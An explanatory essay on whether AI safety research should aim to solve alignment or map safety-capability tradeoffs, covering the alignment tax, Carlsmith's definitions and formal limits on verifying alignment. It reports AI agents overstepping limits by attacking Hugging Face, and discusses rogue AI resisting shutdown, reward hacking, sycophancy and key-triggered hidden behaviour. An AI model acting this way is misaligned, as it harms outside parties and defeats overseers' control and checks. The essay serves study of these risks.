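# Should AI safety research aim to solve alignment or to map the tradeoffs between safety and capability?

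## What are the two aims, and what would count as solving alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people mean it to pursue. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces this concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose should make sure it is the one they want. Researchers still disagree about whose purpose an AI should pursue, and about whether it should follow a user's instructions, the intention behind them, or the values of a whole society. A common minimal definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, leaves these questions open: an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

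Alignment is easy to confuse with safety and with capability. Safety here means the absence of serious harm from an AI system, however that is achieved, and capability means what the system can do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the episode a "misalignment incident". Großmann reports that one agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agents were capable of breaking in, they were not doing what their developer intended, and they harmed an outside company. A network barrier that held would have kept Hugging Face safe without making the agents any better aligned. An AI that does exactly what its operator wants is also dangerous if the operator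 wants to hurt people.

People who work on these risks have two different ideas of what the research is for. Some treat alignment as a problem to solve before anyone builds much more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved it. Others doubt that a complete solution is available. They describe the main goal of safety research as improving the tradeoff between safety and usefulness once very powerful AI exists. Alignment is one way to do that, alongside safeguards and limits on use. Leaving powerful AI switched off is also an option, which provides a great deal of safety but gives up nearly all the usefulness. This framing is approximate because safety and usefulness aren't fully separate. Failing to get useful work out of an AI can itself be dangerous, for example if people needed that work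 to defend themselves against someone else's AI.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers give up to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" suggests only money, when researchers also mean extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. They describe two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must either deploy something unaligned or go without AI. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

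Suppose a company can release a model in March, or work for three more months, using a tenth more computing power, on a version it can trust with its customers' servers. Suppose the second version also completes slightly fewer of the jobs it gets. The tax is the three months, the extra computing power and the drop in completed jobs. Combining these into one figure requires judging how much each matters, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the size of the tax.

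In a 2020 talk, Christiano divided the possible responses to the alignment tax into paying it and reducing it. According to *Alignment tax*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, paying it includes persuading individual actors to accept the tax and helping groups coordinate to accept it together. Reducing it is technical work, in which researchers either improve existing algorithms that are already easy to align, so that they catch up with riskier ones, or make the algorithms that developers already prefer easier to align. By markovial and Dakara's test, the technical work succeeds if the tax falls far enough that developers would be willing to pay it, so it can succeed even if a substantial tax remains.

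### A frontier with four systems

An invented example with numbers makes a tradeoff easier to understand. Suppose evaluators score four AI systems from 0 to 100 for capability and for safety.

| System | Capability | Safety | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | On the frontier |
| B | 80 | 90 | On the frontier |
| C | 75 | 85 | Worse than B on both counts |
| D | 95 | 60 | On the frontier |

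One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. B dominates C, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, because among these three, higher capability always comes with lower safety. These three form the tradeoff frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier.

The amount of safety lost for each point of capability differs along the curve. Going from A to B gains 20 points of capability and loses 5 points of safety, or a quarter of a point of safety per point of capability. Going from B to D gains 15 points and loses 30, or two points each, which is eight times as much. Mapping the tradeoff means measuring these rates, which a developer would want to know before building D. People still have to choose a point on the curve for themselves. A hospital might choose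 A and a games studio D, and neither could use the frontier to show that the other was mistaken.

A developer that withdraws D and offers B has moved along the frontier and paid a tax of 15 points of capability. Now suppose researchers find a method that yields a new system, E, at (90, 92). E dominates B and C, the frontier now runs through A, E and D, and the tax for leaving D has dropped from 15 points to 5. The researchers have pushed the frontier outward. This is Christiano's reduction of the tax, while the move from D to B is a case of paying it. (A developer that swaps C for B has done neither; it has stopped wasting something it could have had for free.)

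A solution to alignment would sit in the corner, near (95, 95). A system there would dominate all four of the original ones, and nobody would have to choose between safety and capability because one system would be best on both. In this picture, a solution lies in the same direction as any other improvement. The two camps disagree about whether the corner is reachable, and whether aiming for it would lead to different research than pushing the curve out a little at a time.

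A safety score of 95 doesn't show whether the missing 5 points represent occasional bad advice or a chance of catastrophe. The capability axis also has no natural end, so a method that reaches the corner for this year's systems may fall well short of it for far more capable ones.

The technical literature describes a second frontier, which has little to do with the four systems. Ayushi Agarwal's 2026 paper on certificates for alignment, which Großmann cites, has "the Pareto frontier of achievable safety guarantees" in its title. The tradeoff there is among the strength of a guarantee, the range of situations it covers and the ease of checking it. A proof that no guarantee can fully achieve all three does not show how much capability a system must give up to be safe.

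### What Carlsmith means by solving the problem

Whether alignment can be solved depends heavily on what counts as solving it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) builds his definition from two goals. One, Safety, is narrower than safety in general because it covers only avoiding what he calls loss of control. In his terms, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its capabilities or trying to escape the environment it runs in. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue behaviour is so widespread, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, whether or not they work together. The term excludes deliberate misuse by humans and cases where people voluntarily hand power to AIs.

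His other goal, Benefits, is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Only access is required, so people would still achieve Benefits if they could use such an AI to cure cancer but decided not to. Carlsmith explains in his 2024 notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, that he chose the word "main" to leave room for tradeoffs, such as some delay or AIs that run 10% slower. A solution in his sense can therefore give up some benefits. Among the invented systems, E at (90, 92) might qualify, depending on what its missing safety points represent.

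Carlsmith counts any loss of control as failure and divides the other outcomes into avoiding, handling and solving the problem. People avoid it if they do not build superintelligent agents, which is how he described the situation in 2025. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely draw out the agents' main useful abilities. For example, they might be able to trust the agents only with mathematical research, or only inside an extremely restrictive environment. They solve it if they achieve both Safety and Benefits, build the agents, and can safely get roughly the performance the agents would give if they were trying their best to do the task in the desired way.

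Avoiding or handling the problem can still bring the benefits, if the cognitive work comes from elsewhere. Carlsmith mentions AI that does not act as an agent, fast AIs only somewhat better than humans, and humans with enhanced cognition. These routes may be slower or more expensive. He calls an outcome with Safety but without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would take it if necessary. Although Carlsmith has done much to define a solution, he also ranks second-best options and leaves open how hard to pursue the benefits.

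Carlsmith sets aside several stricter standards. Safety at all scales would require that people can safely keep building more powerful agents, up to the most powerful possible. He doesn't ask for this because superintelligent assistants would be better placed than today's researchers to work out whether and how to go further safely. Fully competitive safety would require an alignment tax so low that a careful developer could keep pace with extremely incautious ones. He asks only that the tax be low enough to avoid loss of control, given the actual competitors. Permanent safety would rule out loss of control forever, which seems to him an attempt to control the future too tightly.

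The last of the stricter standards is complete alignment, in which AIs fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. It has attracted researchers who picture a superintelligence that pursues its goals without limit and accepts no correction, so that a small error in the goals ruins the whole future. Carlsmith does not assume this. He thinks people should not give up on the ability to correct the AI or shut it down, that restricting its options probably helps, and that it could have firm inhibitions, such as one against lying, as well as long-term goals.

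His 2024 notes divide any AI safety goal into six components, which makes it easier to see where one definition of success is stricter than another.

| Component | What it concerns | What "solved" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | What the AI can do | Long-range planning as an agent, with vastly superhuman general abilities |
| Safety properties | What the AI must not do | It does not cause or join a bad AI takeover |
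| Elicitation | What work people can get from it | Enough to contribute significantly to the main benefits |
| Competitiveness | How the method compares with other ways of building a similar AI | No other actor causes a takeover with a less safe system |
| Verification | How confident people are that the first four goals hold | Strictly speaking, nothing |
| Scaling | How confident people are that the method works on more capable AI | Strictly speaking, nothing |

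On verification, Carlsmith argues in his notes that solving alignment requires the AI to in fact have the right properties, but doesn't require anyone to prove or guarantee that it does. He does not think researchers should even aim for proof. Impossibility results about certifying alignment therefore do not directly affect his definition. But the definition also allows success by luck, since a developer who deploys a superintelligent agent on a hunch and turns out to be right has met it. That is acceptable in a description of a good outcome, but a developer has to decide before the outcome is known, when justified confidence is most of what there is to go on. Carlsmith does accept that verification is important in practice.

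His definition is also weaker than the word "solved" suggests. Carlsmith points out that one developer could solve the problem in his sense too late, when a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere or more reckless developers hold too much of the power, and humanity could lose control soon afterwards. The successful developer would still have safe, superintelligent help in dealing with the situation. Carlsmith values that help above the other benefits, especially help with making the next generation of AI safe. In short, he defines a solution as a method that makes AI of a stated capability level safe without giving up its main benefits, so anyone who claims or denies that such a method exists needs to name the level.

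### A lower bar for safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known AI pessimists, sets the bar for safety much lower. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for provable alignment, an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty of any kind. In his notes, Carlsmith paraphrases this type of definition as a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't use such a minimal definition himself because he wants to describe a fuller solution than safe access to one narrow and powerful ability.

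Yudkowsky can set a low bar because he thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to something less than certain. He thinks a team that got that far could bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, the middle of the range hardly matters, and there is little point in charting how much safety each unit of effort or lost capability would bring. If risk falls gradually instead, a tradeoff frontier would be most useful between 50% and 5%. *AGI Ruin* states the belief confidently but offers no measurements to support it.

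The bar is low on safety and very high on capability. The "pivotal" task must prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AI. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. A weak AI could not do it. He says that a sponge is also very safe, but having one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. If the task needs a capability of 80, system A's extra 5 points of safety don't help, and the left-hand part of the frontier no longer matters. People who want to manage the tradeoff assume that giving up some capability makes the world somewhat safer. Yudkowsky thinks that below a certain level of capability it only gains time, because others will go on to build the more capable system.

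Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The problem, he argues, is that researchers don't have that textbook and will get only one try once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone.

Christiano had a different idea of success. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he only wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them, whereas he thinks MIRI takes success to mean guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. This description of MIRI is Christiano's, not MIRI's own, but it is compatible with MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky's willingness to settle for a 50% risk. Yudkowsky's 50% applies to one AI doing one task, and the purpose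 of that task is to make sure that nobody builds an unaligned AI afterwards.

### Whether "solved" is the wrong word

Some writers object to talk of solving alignment. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 forum post, likens the hope for one decisive alignment paper to the hope for a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". Part of its argument is that each possible target for alignment has problems. An AI could follow its individual users, but users sometimes want harmful things, and OpenAI had just withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because positive user feedback had made it too sycophantic. Shareholders would push the AI towards profit, majorities might use it to oppress minorities, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. An objective morality might be a suitable target if one exists, but people who relied on an AI to find it would have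 to trust the AI before they could accept its answer.

The post also argues that alignment has to be maintained as circumstances change. It compares this to raising a child, which parents never finish solving, and to marriage, which spouses keep renegotiating as they age. Similarly, central banks keep intervening in economies that no theory has made immune to recession. The post still calls for the best alignment techniques available.

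One commenter replied that most societies have a fairly consistent answer to whose wishes count. Competent adults decide about their own welfare and may not seriously harm others, and AI companies' usage policies follow much the same rule. The rule leaves plenty of hard cases, but it is enough to condemn the outcomes that Carlsmith's Safety is about, which users, developers, shareholders and majorities would all reject.

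One weakness of the analogies is that they come from parts of life in which people can fail and try again. According to the post, about 40% of marriages end in divorce, but divorced people can remarry. Yudkowsky's central worry is an AI whose first serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it. If he is right, continual adjustment is a poor model for the most dangerous step, even if it describes the years before that step well. If failures stay survivable as AI becomes more capable, the comparison with marriages and economies is much stronger.

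Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a longer case in his November 2026 paper, starting with the target, which he thinks nobody has defined. He argues that bad results alone don't make an AI misaligned. Suppose an AI in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and Transformers later caused severe harm. The AI did nothing wrong by the standards of 2000, but under a definition based on outcomes, it would count as misaligned decades later. Großmann concludes that people must set the target beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. But people disagree about what the target should be, they have incomplete evidence about what anyone wants, and what they want changes, sometimes because of AI itself. If everyday contact with AI systems made people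 more willing to let AIs act on their own, the systems would have shifted the standard by which people judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift".

This argument is strong against a demand for AI that embodies human values, but Carlsmith's definition requires much less. Carlsmith imagines an AI whose written rules imply that it should lie to a suspected terrorist, in a situation the writers never considered, so it is unclear what they intended. If the rules implied that the AI should start killing all humans, the writers clearly would not have intended that, and people can write down such prohibitions in advance, as Großmann requires. Großmann's objection is stronger against the other half of the definition, getting an AI to do a task "in the desired way", because people can seriously disagree about what is desired when the task is giving political or medical advice.

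Großmann also considers a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who accept that people hold different values and would align AI with principles that a fair process produces. He finds this more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. He is right, but that may well be an easier problem. People who disagree deeply about values often accept the result of an election or a court case, even when they lose. His point about change still applies, because a process that was fair to people's views in one decade would have to run again in the next. Such a target can be definite at any given time and still need revision, which is roughly what the category-mistake post says about alignment as a whole.

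Großmann next claims that alignment is not solvable even when people have settled on a target, since nobody can reliably build or certify a system that meets it across open-ended use. He cites impossibility proofs in computer science, the ways AI systems can evade monitoring, and the fact that training rewards imperfect stand-ins for what people want. He accepts that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that worst-case proofs do not rule out success with a particular system. Most of this does not refute Carlsmith's definition, which never required a guarantee. Großmann's argument from scale is harder to dismiss, because a system that fails once in ten million uses will still fail about ten times in a hundred million, and an AI that can copy itself can spread a single failure. Großmann agrees that many applications tolerate such errors. Whether they are compatible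 with Carlsmith's Safety depends on how many failures, and of what kind, it would take for people to lose control.

Finally, Großmann argues that alignment would not be sufficient, because aligned systems can combine into harmful groups. He cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could drive a population of agents to the opposite of the position each held by default. Großmann concedes that no such study shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. These studies are fair evidence that safety training does not automatically carry over from single agents to groups, but weaker evidence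 about how truly aligned agents would behave together.

Carlsmith's definition covers part of this, because it depends on what happens to the world and not on the character of a single model. If many agents, each harmless alone, together took power that nobody meant them to have, Safety would have failed and the problem would not be solved. The definition does not cover Großmann's example of predictive policing, in which a program sends more police to a district, the police observe more crime there, and the program learns from their reports and sends still more. No system in that loop seeks power or goes rogue, so people could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and still suffer a great deal of this kind of harm.

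## Can alignment be guaranteed in principle?

Großmann's case against certifying open-ended AI relies on proofs from theoretical computer science. A certificate is a proof that a system meets a stated specification on every input in a stated domain. Programmers can certify a sorting program, for example, by proving from the way it works that it will put any list in order, including lists nobody has tried. Agarwal (2026) considers whether alignment can be certified too in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, which she revised in May 2026 as *No Certificate for Alignment*. She concludes in both versions that no procedure for checking alignment can have three desirable properties at once.

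A checking procedure takes a system and returns a verdict of "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Agarwal also wants the verdict to cover every input the system could ever receive, not just a test set. The procedure is tractable if it finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For example, a check is tractable if it takes eight times as long when the number of neurons doubles. A check that takes twice as long for every extra neuron is intractable, and if it needed one second for 20 neurons, it would need about 35,000 years for 60.

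Agarwal assumes for the sake of argument that someone has defined alignment exactly, as a score between 0 and 1, and that a system counts as aligned if it scores within a small tolerance of 1. She doesn't think anyone has such a definition, and she considers it meaningless to call a system "99% aligned" without one. The assumption makes her result stronger, because even people who fully agreed on a definition would still have to check whether a system meets it.

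### Programs that defeat their checkers

One of Agarwal's two theorems, the semantic barrier, is that no sound and complete procedure runs in polynomial time. For programs in general, the obstacle is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never produces harmful output" is one such property.

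*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that no checker can always correctly tell whether a program is aligned. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code and acts against the verdict. If the verdict is "aligned", the program produces a harmful output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only harmless ones. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

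This proof needs programs with unlimited memory, and Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly of this kind. For finite networks she relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Finding an input on which such a network violates a simple specification is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 100 units has up to 2^100 patterns of activity, about 10^30, and a checker may have to search through many of them. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists, but nobody has proved it, so this part of the theorem depends on an assumption.

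Both results concern checkers that must work on any system. Rice's theorem still allows someone to verify a particular program, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the work by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), stresses that the lack of a general test does not make it impossible to build a provably aligned AI. It recommends that developers assemble systems from parts and operations that already have proofs, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to check it. Whether anyone can build a useful AI that way is an engineering question that Rice's theorem does not answer.

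### What a checker misses when it can only run tests

Agarwal's other theorem, the statistical barrier, is that no sound and tractable procedure can be complete. This rules out the same combination as the semantic barrier, so either theorem would be enough for her conclusion. But the reason is different, because here the checker learns about a system only by testing inputs and looking at the outputs, and it can test only a limited number in a limited time.

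Her example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it answers yes if the number is at or above its threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tests no input in that range gets the same answers from both. If it passes both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

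The same reasoning gives a minimum for how many aligned classifiers a sound checker must reject. If it makes *n* queries, they divide the line from 0 to 1 into at most *n* + 1 gaps, so the longest gap has a length of at least 1/(*n* + 1). Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds is in the middle of that gap. All classifiers with thresholds inside the gap answer the queries identically, and half of them are misaligned, so a sound checker has to reject them all, including the aligned half. If every threshold is equally likely, at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of all classifiers are aligned but fail the check. This share is 5% for 9 queries, 0.5% for 99 and 0.05% for 999.

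This derivation puts the boundary in the worst possible place after the checker has chosen its queries. In the original example, everyone knows the boundary is 0.05. One query at 0.05 is then enough, because the classifier answers yes there only if its threshold is 0.05 or lower. A checker that can read the classifier's code doesn't need that query, since it can look up the threshold. The statistical barrier is therefore a limit on testing from the outside. It applies to a researcher who can reach a model only through a company's website, but the company has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

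In another respect, the example is too easy. A threshold classifier has only one number to get wrong, whereas a large network can behave well on every input tested and badly on another. Trying ten values of one variable takes ten queries, but trying every combination of ten values for 100 variables takes 10^100. In the March version of her paper, Agarwal mentions agents trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. They learned to run to the end of the level, not to the coin. No test with the coin in its usual place could reveal this, although a tester who thought of moving the coin would have seen it immediately.

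In March, Agarwal used such cases to argue for a third barrier, which is not one of the two in the May version. She claimed that two systems could give the same output for every input and still differ in alignment because they differ internally. This conflicts with her use of Rice's theorem, which requires alignment to depend only on what a system does. The CoinRun agents don't support the claim either, because they behave differently from coin-seeking agents once the coin is moved.

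### Three kinds of partial guarantee

Agarwal shows that a checker can have any two of the three properties.

| Given up | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers, which search all cases | A proof or a counterexample, possibly after an impractical wait |
| Completeness | Quick bounds on the output, or a smaller set of inputs | A proof for some systems or inputs, and no verdict on the rest |
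| Soundness | Benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, scores from a learned reward model | A quick verdict on any system, which may be wrong |

A checker can easily have two of the three properties without being useful. One that rejects everything is sound and fast, and one that passes everything is complete and fast. The important question is how much of the missing property a checker can recover, so Agarwal describes a continuous frontier of partial guarantees between the three corners. She thinks exact solvers are already practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. If developers instead limit the set of inputs, she thinks ensuring that the set covers what the system will meet in use may be harder than the proof itself.

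Today's evaluations of leading models lack soundness. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's 2023 claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. She accepts that the figure describes OpenAI's own test set, but it puts no bound on the rate for other requests. Testing can still support a statistical guarantee. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, as long as the uses resemble the tests and the testers can recognise a failure. Agarwal doubts that testers can do so reliably, because they judge alignment by imperfect stand-ins for what people want.

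To illustrate the frontier, she trained a small network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1, a square she calls the safe region. She applied interval bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. She tested it on ten nested squares covering from 4% to 100% of the safe region. The method certified that the specification held on squares covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002, far below the required 0.5.

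This result has simpler explanations than the theorems Agarwal takes it to confirm. Interval bounds are loose. If *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, then *x* minus *x* is always 0, but a method that treats the two as separate ranges gives an answer between −0.5 and 0.5. Such errors build up from layer to layer. An exact check would have been easy for a network of this size, because its 32 units correspond to 32 lines, which cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output changes linearly within each piece, so checking the corners is enough. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. If any of its errors fell in the safe region, the specification was false there and a sound method was right not to certify it. The experiment also does not test the statistical barrier, which is about checkers that only run queries, because interval bounds use the network's weights. It does show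 how a fast, sound method can stop giving answers as the region grows.

An inconclusive check also doesn't make a system misaligned. Most software in use today has no proof of correctness, and much of it works. Likewise, a system that nobody can certify could still meet Carlsmith's definition of a solution.

### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues describe two ways around the undecidability that Rice proved. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, and it has a fixed number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. Trying them all is hopeless in practice, because an input of just 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of plain text, has about 10^301 possible values.

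Their more practical proposal is a filter, in which a judge function inspects each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to understand the network inside. Melo and colleagues accept that the filter takes extra computation and that the default answers may make the system less accurate, which is an example of an alignment tax. The guarantee is only as good as the judge. It is easy to write a judge that checks whether a number is between 0 and 1, but building one that reliably recognises harmful medical advice would require solving most of the problem first. Agents are harder to filter because a model that runs in a loop may never reach a final output for the judge to inspect. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps so that the agent always stops, but a judge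 that checks outputs one at a time may still miss their combined effects.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this works only for a fixed system. He agrees that a checker can in principle verify a particular finite system at a particular moment, but he proves that if the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will still be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe after a modification. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because an overseer able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking.

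Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion depends on his definition of "general", which covers only systems capable of open-ended self-modification. He calls a system narrow once its behaviour has stopped evolving. A brilliant AI scientist that could not change itself would be narrow by this standard, so his theorem does not show that such a scientist cannot be certified as safe. Self-modification doesn't always rule out certification either. A developer could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, a technique programmers call proof-carrying code. He counts this technique as a sacrifice, which is fair because the developer would have to reject some safe changes that have no available proof, so the AI would improve more slowly.

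### Yao's five barriers

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much more sweeping claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that machine learning is useful because people cannot list all the rules that govern complicated behaviour, but that training an AI to be safe would take examples covering all of those rules. This argument would also show that no network can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that. Networks do learn it by generalising from incomplete examples, though they make mistakes, so the argument shows at most that perfection is unlikely.

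Yao supports the claim with five mathematical barriers. Safe systems supposedly have zero volume in the space of possible networks, so training will almost surely never reach one. Checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of Katz's result, because one bad input proves a system unsafe but nothing equally simple proves it safe. A system needs more than a million real examples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster. Safety rules contain more information than a network can store. Finally, training for greater capability generally works against safety.

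Yao's argument that the set of safe networks has zero volume is weak. Yao reasons that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks is thin and that some tiny change can always push a network across it. But a disc also has a thin edge, and it still has an area, and a small step from its centre stays inside it. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the safe set has some volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 0.372% (about 186) kept the probability of a hazard below 1%, and a set with zero volume would almost certainly have contained none of them. However, the experiment used a looser standard of safety than the theorem does.

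In a related calculation, Yao counts the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits and supposes that only one is safe. But engineers do not choose functions at random, which is why every pocket calculator performs correct multiplication, an equally rare function. The argument about disasters leaves out simulation, which lets pilots practise for engine failures without experiencing real ones. The main argument for the storage barrier includes no estimate of how many bits the rules require or how many a network could hold. The claim about training assumes that capability comes from broad patterns and safety from sharp exceptions. That may well be true in some cases, but it doesn't establish that every training method has to sacrifice one for the other.

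Yao considers the objection that problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy in practice, and replies that a powerful AI searches for edge cases, so it will find the rare situations in which its safety fails. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a system. But the hardness result is about the worst system, and a developer who can choose what to build can avoid systems that are hard to check. The developer would have less choice if a misaligned AI helped design its successor and tried to hide something. Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. Refusing to run any system that comes without a proof would protect the developer, but would again mean rejecting some good systems.

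Yao ends with three options: limit capability until verification is feasible, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. The last option is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment is impossible, and it is close to what Melo and colleagues recommend.

### The cost of agreeing on values

Guarantees could also fail before anyone checks a system, because people and AIs have to agree on what it should do. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication reaching agreement takes. His model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, each of which scores possible situations from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective differ by at most a small amount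 ε.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, *N* agents must exchange at least on the order of *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits to agree on *M* objectives to within a tolerance ε, however intelligent they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, whereas closer agreement adds relatively little. For 3 agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, apart from an unknown constant factor. That is very little data, but the amount becomes impractical when there are far more objectives, for example if every situation needs its own, or when billions of people all have to agree with one another.

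The number of possible situations can be a worse problem. Agents with limited computing power learn by sampling situations, and Nayebi shows that if the situations they disagree about are rare, the number of samples they need may grow exponentially with the number of situations. He concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, where an AI will somewhere exploit flaws in its score instead of doing the intended task. He recommends that overseers concentrate on the situations where safety matters most. These are also worst-case results, so they show only that some combinations of objectives and beliefs require this many samples. People who already share most of their assumptions might need far fewer. Nayebi also provides procedures by which the agents reach agreement, and he calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people keep the objectives few and use the structure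 of the task.

Nayebi's candidate for a small set of objectives is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. His companion paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher goal. Such an agent could spend forever making tiny improvements on the first goal, so Nayebi turns the higher goals into tests of the agent's next step. The agent passes the first test by waiting for approval, and it can act once a person approves. He proves that an agent that follows this ranking is corrigible even over many steps and with incomplete information, and that small errors in learning or planning raise the chance of failure only gradually.

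There were proofs about corrigibility before Nayebi's, although he describes the problem as having been open for a decade. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", though a strong enough attacker might break it. Holtman's and Nayebi's proofs both start from an agent whose objective is known. Neither shows how to train a neural network to have that objective, and Nayebi also proves that no procedure can verify that an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will stay corrigible forever. He finds that verification over a short horizon is feasible, so people could audit an agent repeatedly. Even with these limits, corrigibility is a much more definite target than human values, and it would cover a large part of what Carlsmith means by Safety.

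### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed plan for certifying powerful AI. It calls for developers of dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The plan has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If the verifier can't produce a full proof, it may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

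This plan avoids Agarwal's trilemma by giving up completeness. Some safe systems may have no proof that anyone can find, but the developer needs just one useful system with a proof and can discard the rest. Finding that proof may take enormous effort, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope to give the task to AI systems that work only on mathematics and know little about the outside world. Checking a finished proof is far easier. They point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so people would need to trust that code rather than the AI that found the proof.

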